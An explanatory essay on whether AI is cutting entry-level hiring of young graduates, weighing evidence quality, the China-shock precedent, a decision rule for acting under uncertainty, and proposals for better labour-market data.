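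Some of these questions remain unsettled years later. Studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about their effect on employment, and economists still dispute how many jobs the US lost to trade with China.

In 2025 a New York Fed chart spread widely because it showed unemployment of 7.5% among recent computer engineering graduates and 6.1% among recent computer science graduates. Many readers took it as a sign that AI was closing off technical careers. O'Brien showed in the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* that the 95% interval for the 7.5% figure ran from about 4% to 11%, and the interval for physics graduates ran from 2% to 12%. The data were also two years old, from the 2023 American Community Survey.

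The chart's main fault was noise, which O'Brien reduced by combining six computing degrees. In the combined data, unemployment among recent graduates rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023, a real deterioration. Yet 90% of them had a job, a higher share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic. The correction shows that the chart proved little, but it leaves open how these graduates were doing by 2025, since O'Brien expected their prospects to have worsened after 2023.

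Other graduate statistics are biased in ways that a larger sample would not fix. *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* points out that a 23-year-old graduate has usually spent less time in work than a 23-year-old who left education at 18. Comparing people of the same age therefore overstates the decline in graduates' prospects, though the decline is real.

### What reliable early signals have in common

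Blinder's ranking and the 47% estimate covered which jobs were vulnerable, but not how many would disappear or by when, so almost no outcome could contradict them. A useful early signal needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong and a placebo group, meaning people whom the suspected cause should not affect. If the placebo group shows the same change, something else is probably responsible. Researchers should fix the method in advance so that they cannot choose the version that gives the clearest result. Publishing the results regularly then lets anyone see whether the pattern lasts. The payroll count is published this way each month, and its errors are made public every year.

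| Feature | Stanford payroll study | Massenkoff and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction made beforehand | Partly: exposure scores from 2023, no forecast of size | Partly: same ratings, but later data on Claude use |
| Placebo group | Partly: older workers pass, pandemic years fail | Yes: no fall among workers over 25 |
| Method fixed in advance | No: headline measure and data processing changed | Partly: approach set early, usage scores will change |
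| Regular publication | Yes: monthly dashboard since 2026 | Planned, at no fixed interval |

The exposure scores are the best evidence of an advance prediction, and two of the alternative scores that the Stanford researchers tried are older than ChatGPT. But the scores ranked occupations and did not forecast which workers would lose out. Experiments in customer support had found that AI helped novices most, so an observer in 2023 might have expected more junior hiring. The explanation based on codified and tacit knowledge gained attention only as the figures for young workers appeared.

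Comparing young workers with older ones helps rule out an industry slump, but not a hiring freeze, which would spare older workers. The pandemic years are also a placebo test, because generative AI could not have affected hiring in 2020, yet jobs exposed to AI still moved differently from others. Massenkoff and McCrory's result holds up better against its placebo group, but the fall among young workers is barely statistically significant.

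The Stanford study does worst on method, although the researchers describe the changes openly and report how the old filters perform on the new data. Massenkoff and McCrory set out their approach before they expected large effects, to avoid analysis after the fact, and calculated how big a rise in unemployment they could detect. But their measure of exposure will change as people use Claude for new tasks, so a later update could compare different groups of workers.

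The Stanford claim has been public since August 2025, and the gap has widened since then. That is a real but lenient test of the claim, because the 2025 versions included no forecast of how far the gap would widen or when it would stop widening, and so no threshold at which the claim would have failed.

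## When is it reasonable to act before the cause is known?

Early signals about jobs can be wrong, but waiting for certainty also does harm, because a new class of students looks for work every year. Governments, universities and employers therefore have to decide how to respond to weak early-career hiring while economists still disagree about its cause.

### The case for waiting

Kolko, who reviewed the evidence for Brookings, calls it inconclusive and considers it premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups of workers. Even a solid finding about today's job market would be a weak guide to the future, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data while firms reorganised around them. Kolko assesses the research and does not tell governments to do nothing, but the review gives good reasons for waiting to act.

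A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, warns that without better data policymakers "risk getting the policy response wrong". For example, if remote work is the main reason firms hire fewer beginners, limiting AI use would reduce productivity somewhat and leave beginners as poorly supervised as before.

Acting on a wrong forecast can also do lasting damage. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals kept training them, but many were short of radiologists years later. Following his advice would have made the shortage much worse and slow to fix, because training a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years after a first degree.

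### The case for using early signals

Miners used to carry canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it harmed people. When a canary collapsed, the miners left without first finding the source of the gas. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* takes its title from this practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the gap they found, but they publish monthly updates on it so that others can watch for trouble.

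Waiting to act can harm young people for years. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, reports on a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser. Lipson points out that people who start work when few firms are hiring tend to suffer long-term economic penalties, and that less advantaged graduates lose the most. Firms that hire no juniors now will also have fewer experienced staff to promote later.

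Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, believes that about ten people using AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did then. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will keep people from facing the problem. His estimate is an informed judgement about what AI can do, but it doesn't show that employers have already cut junior jobs.

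*Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Alex Imas of the University of Chicago has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time. Kolko also wants better data, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to do in the meantime.

### How long it took to measure the China shock

Economists can take years to establish a cause, as they did with the effects of trade with China. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, and the share grew faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The best-known estimate of the effect on US workers, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, came out in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, though drafts had circulated a year or two earlier.

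Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. The areas facing the most competition had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force, and more of their residents drew disability and other benefits. The three economists attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition.

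By the time their paper came out, the surge in imports had been over for about three years. Manufacturing employment had fallen from about 17 million in 2000 to about 12 million, though automation and two recessions also contributed. The same economists later found that wages and employment in the hardest-hit areas were still depressed a decade after the shock began.

The delay mattered less for some policies than for others. Tariffs imposed in 2003 would have rested on a guess, since many economists then blamed automation or the 2001 recession for factory job losses. Job-search help for laid-off factory workers would have made sense whichever explanation was right. But the main federal programme for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offered retraining and extra benefits only to people whose job losses the Labor Department had linked to trade. A similar rule for AI would exclude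 most of the young people at issue, because a graduate who was never hired has no job loss to link to AI.

The comparison has limits. Losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in particular towns. Brookings notes that many occupations highly exposed to AI, such as office administration, are instead spread across the country, so people who lose such work may find other jobs nearby. Trade researchers also had customs records of which goods arrived and when. There is no comparable record of when a particular firm began using AI, so a reliable estimate of its effects could take even longer.

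### Estimates of AI systems that firms no longer use

Chinese-made furniture did not change much between 2001 and 2013, so a late estimate of its effect on American furniture workers was still relevant. AI changes much faster. Suppose researchers follow firms for two years after they adopt AI in 2023, receive the employment records in 2026 and publish in 2027. Even an excellent estimate would describe only how the systems of 2023 to 2025 affected hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish workplaces, for example, came out in 2026 with records that end in 2024. The randomised trial of discounted AI subscriptions that Chandar proposed would have the same problem.

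An estimate for old systems can still be useful. If it shows that firms cut junior hiring when AI completes whole tasks, but not when it assists people, that difference may well hold for newer systems. The size of the old effect may not be a minimum, though. Better systems might replace more beginners, but they might also take over senior staff's work, or make a firm's products cheap enough that it hires more people of every age.

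Fast signals also go out of date quickly, since a payroll figure for June 2026 partly reflects hiring decisions from years earlier. But they are updated every month, whereas researchers usually publish a causal estimate once.

Some evidence also becomes harder to collect over time. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is for managers to separate AI's effects from those of other changes they made at the same time. A survey that asks firms in 2030 how AI affected their hiring in 2024 would get poor answers.

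### A rule for deciding

It makes sense to act on an uncertain signal if:

probability that the signal is right × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of losses if AI is cutting junior hiring, but none if AI is not the cause. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that AI is the cause exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. At 30%, for example, the expected saving is $1.5 billion, which is more than the programme costs. Only losses the programme can prevent count, so if it could prevent only $2.5 billion, the threshold would rise to 40%.

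The threshold falls if the government can reverse its decision. For example, it might be able to cancel the programme and recover $0.6 billion if AI turns out not to be the cause. It would then gain $4 billion if the signal is right and lose only $0.4 billion if it is wrong, so it should act if the signal has more than about a 9% chance of being right. If a mistaken programme instead did a further $1 billion of damage, the threshold would be 33%.

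The option to wait for better information can raise the threshold for acting now. Suppose a study will show for certain in a year whether AI is the cause, but by then $1 billion of the losses will be unavoidable. If the government waits, it spends money only if AI is the cause, and then gains $3 billion (4 − 1). At a 40% probability that AI is the cause, waiting is worth $1.2 billion on average and acting now is worth $1 billion. Acting now is better only if the probability is above 50%.

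| Situation | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The decision cannot wait, and the cost is lost if the signal is wrong | 20% |
| As above, but $0.6 billion is recoverable | 9% |
| As in the first row, but a mistake does $1 billion of further damage | 33% |
| A year's wait gives a certain answer but makes $1 billion of losses unavoidable | 50% |
| As above, but the wait makes $3 billion of losses unavoidable | 25% |
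| A year's wait costs $1 billion, and the study has an even chance of settling nothing | 33% |
| A year's wait costs $1 billion, and $0.6 billion of the programme's cost is recoverable | 29% |

Two people who agree on the evidence can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act. Waiting makes most sense when a decisive study is coming soon and little harm will happen before then. Neither condition clearly holds for junior hiring, because most studies so far cannot isolate the cause, and any study that does will describe older AI systems. The rule is also less precise than it looks. Nobody knows how much harm a given programme would prevent, and readers of the same studies can arrive at very different probabilities depending on how far they think those studies share a bias.

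### Which responses depend on the cause

The probability that matters depends on the policy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that beginners are finding fewer openings in office work, and a 40% chance that AI is the main reason. A placement service that costs 1 and avoids losses of 5 if openings have fallen, whatever the cause, has an average benefit of 4.5, well above its cost. A tax on automation that costs 3 in lost productivity and avoids losses of 5 only if AI is the main reason has an average benefit of 2, which is less than its cost.

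Lipson's paper, as Fain describes it, sorts remedies by the job-market problem they address. Young people may lack the skills employers want, or have the skills but not find suitable employers. There may be too few entry-level jobs, or beginners may cost more than they are expected to produce. Each of these problems could exist with or without AI.

| Response | When it helps | If AI is not the main cause |
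|---|---|---|
| Better data on hiring and AI use | Under any explanation | Still worthwhile |
| Job-search and placement help | Openings exist but young people miss them | Still worthwhile |
| Apprenticeships and training at work | Beginners lack skills or experience | Still worthwhile, especially if remote work has weakened training |
| Temporary subsidies for hiring beginners | Beginners cost too much at first | Worthwhile in a general hiring freeze |
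| Lower interest rates | Employers everywhere are reluctant to hire | More worthwhile |
| Taxes or limits on automation | Firms give beginners' work to AI | A cost with almost no benefit |

Supporters of early action mainly point to measures that would be worthwhile whether or not AI is the cause. Lipson argues that countries will not regret using this moment to repair weak links between education and work. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty "is no excuse" for failing to pass policies that can help workers now.

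These responses still cost money, and some would work badly if the diagnosis is wrong. If the problem is too few openings, training makes applicants better prepared but doesn't add jobs. A hiring subsidy can also pay firms to recruit graduates they would have hired anyway. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted policies that governments can adjust, on the grounds that AI's effects will probably vary between workers.

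Taxes or limits on automation need much stronger evidence, showing both that AI is the cause and that the harm to beginners outweighs what customers and other workers gain from cheaper services. A tax on all AI spending would also fall on firms whose staff use AI as an assistant, where the payroll data show no losses among young workers. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US, an organisation with more than $500 million, is exploring changes to corporate taxes that would help keep people in work.

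Governments could also set labour-market thresholds in advance and expand support for workers once the data cross them, as recommended in SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the December 2026 report of a task force run by a US think tank and the chipmaker Nvidia. This avoids arguing about the cause during a crisis, but the choice of measure matters. A threshold based on unemployment would probably miss a hiring slowdown, because so few of the affected graduates count as unemployed. One based on the Stanford study's within-firm estimate could have been crossed in 2025 but not in 2026, after the researchers changed how they processed the data.

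### Attempts to shorten the wait

In September 2025, more than 40 economists and policy experts asked the US Labor Secretary for better data on AI and jobs. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised their *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer*, and the signatories included four Nobel laureates, two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, and Brynjolfsson and Chandar. They said they disagreed about AI's likely effects and the right policies but agreed on the need for data.

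They asked the department to reverse the fall in response rates to the Current Population Survey (CPS) and to enlarge the survey's sample, which last grew in 2001, from 50,000 households to 60,000. They also proposed an extra set of CPS questions about AI, entry-level work and training. Even doubling the sample would only reduce the typical chance error in the monthly count of young software developers from about 17% to about 12%, which is still too large to detect most monthly changes. The extra questions could add more, because the CPS has no questions about AI.

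The government's main project is the AI Workforce Research Hub, which the White House called for in July 2025. The Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025) gave January 2026 as the launch date. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported that in April an official was still promising it in "the coming months".

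The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data or insights. They include Indeed, Lightcast and Ramp, whose records economists already use to study AI and hiring, but not ADP, Revelio Labs or Anthropic. In August, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Acting Secretary Keith Sonderling said that the government "does not have the data" and that the department had signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. He promised to make the findings public, but by late 2026 the hub had apparently not published any.

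The most promising proposal is to link records that the government already holds. The Census Bureau surveys firms about whether they use AI, and its employment records show whom each firm hires and what it pays them. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* notes that the two sets of data are not connected, and Goldschlag recommends linking them. Researchers could then compare junior hiring at firms that do and don't use AI, using workers' actual ages and without relying on online résumés. The bureau has asked about AI in one of its surveys since 2023, so the comparison could start with data from past years.

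Linking the records would fix errors in measuring adoption, but firms would still choose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters could distort the comparison. The Census Bureau also broadened its AI question in November 2025, which raised the share of firms reporting AI use from 10% to 17%, so researchers would have to treat earlier and later answers separately.

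Goldschlag also suggests adding workers' occupations to the employment records, either from tax returns or from employers' reports to state unemployment insurance systems. Washington state already requires employers to report occupations. A national register of new hires could show a change in hiring in about five weeks, compared with about three quarters for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, because employers must report each hire within 20 days and states pass the reports on at least twice a month.

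As of August 2026, Congress had not required any of this. A Republican senator introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a witness at a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, also asked for surveys to be linked and for wage records to include occupations. The layoff rule would miss most of what the studies of young workers find, because firms do not announce that they have stopped recruiting. California's tracker may have the same gap, since Moon (2026), in *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses*, describes it as covering job losses.

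The Stanford lab and ADP have published monthly figures on young workers since 2026, moving faster than the government. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics is switching its state-level figures on job openings and turnover from monthly to annual.
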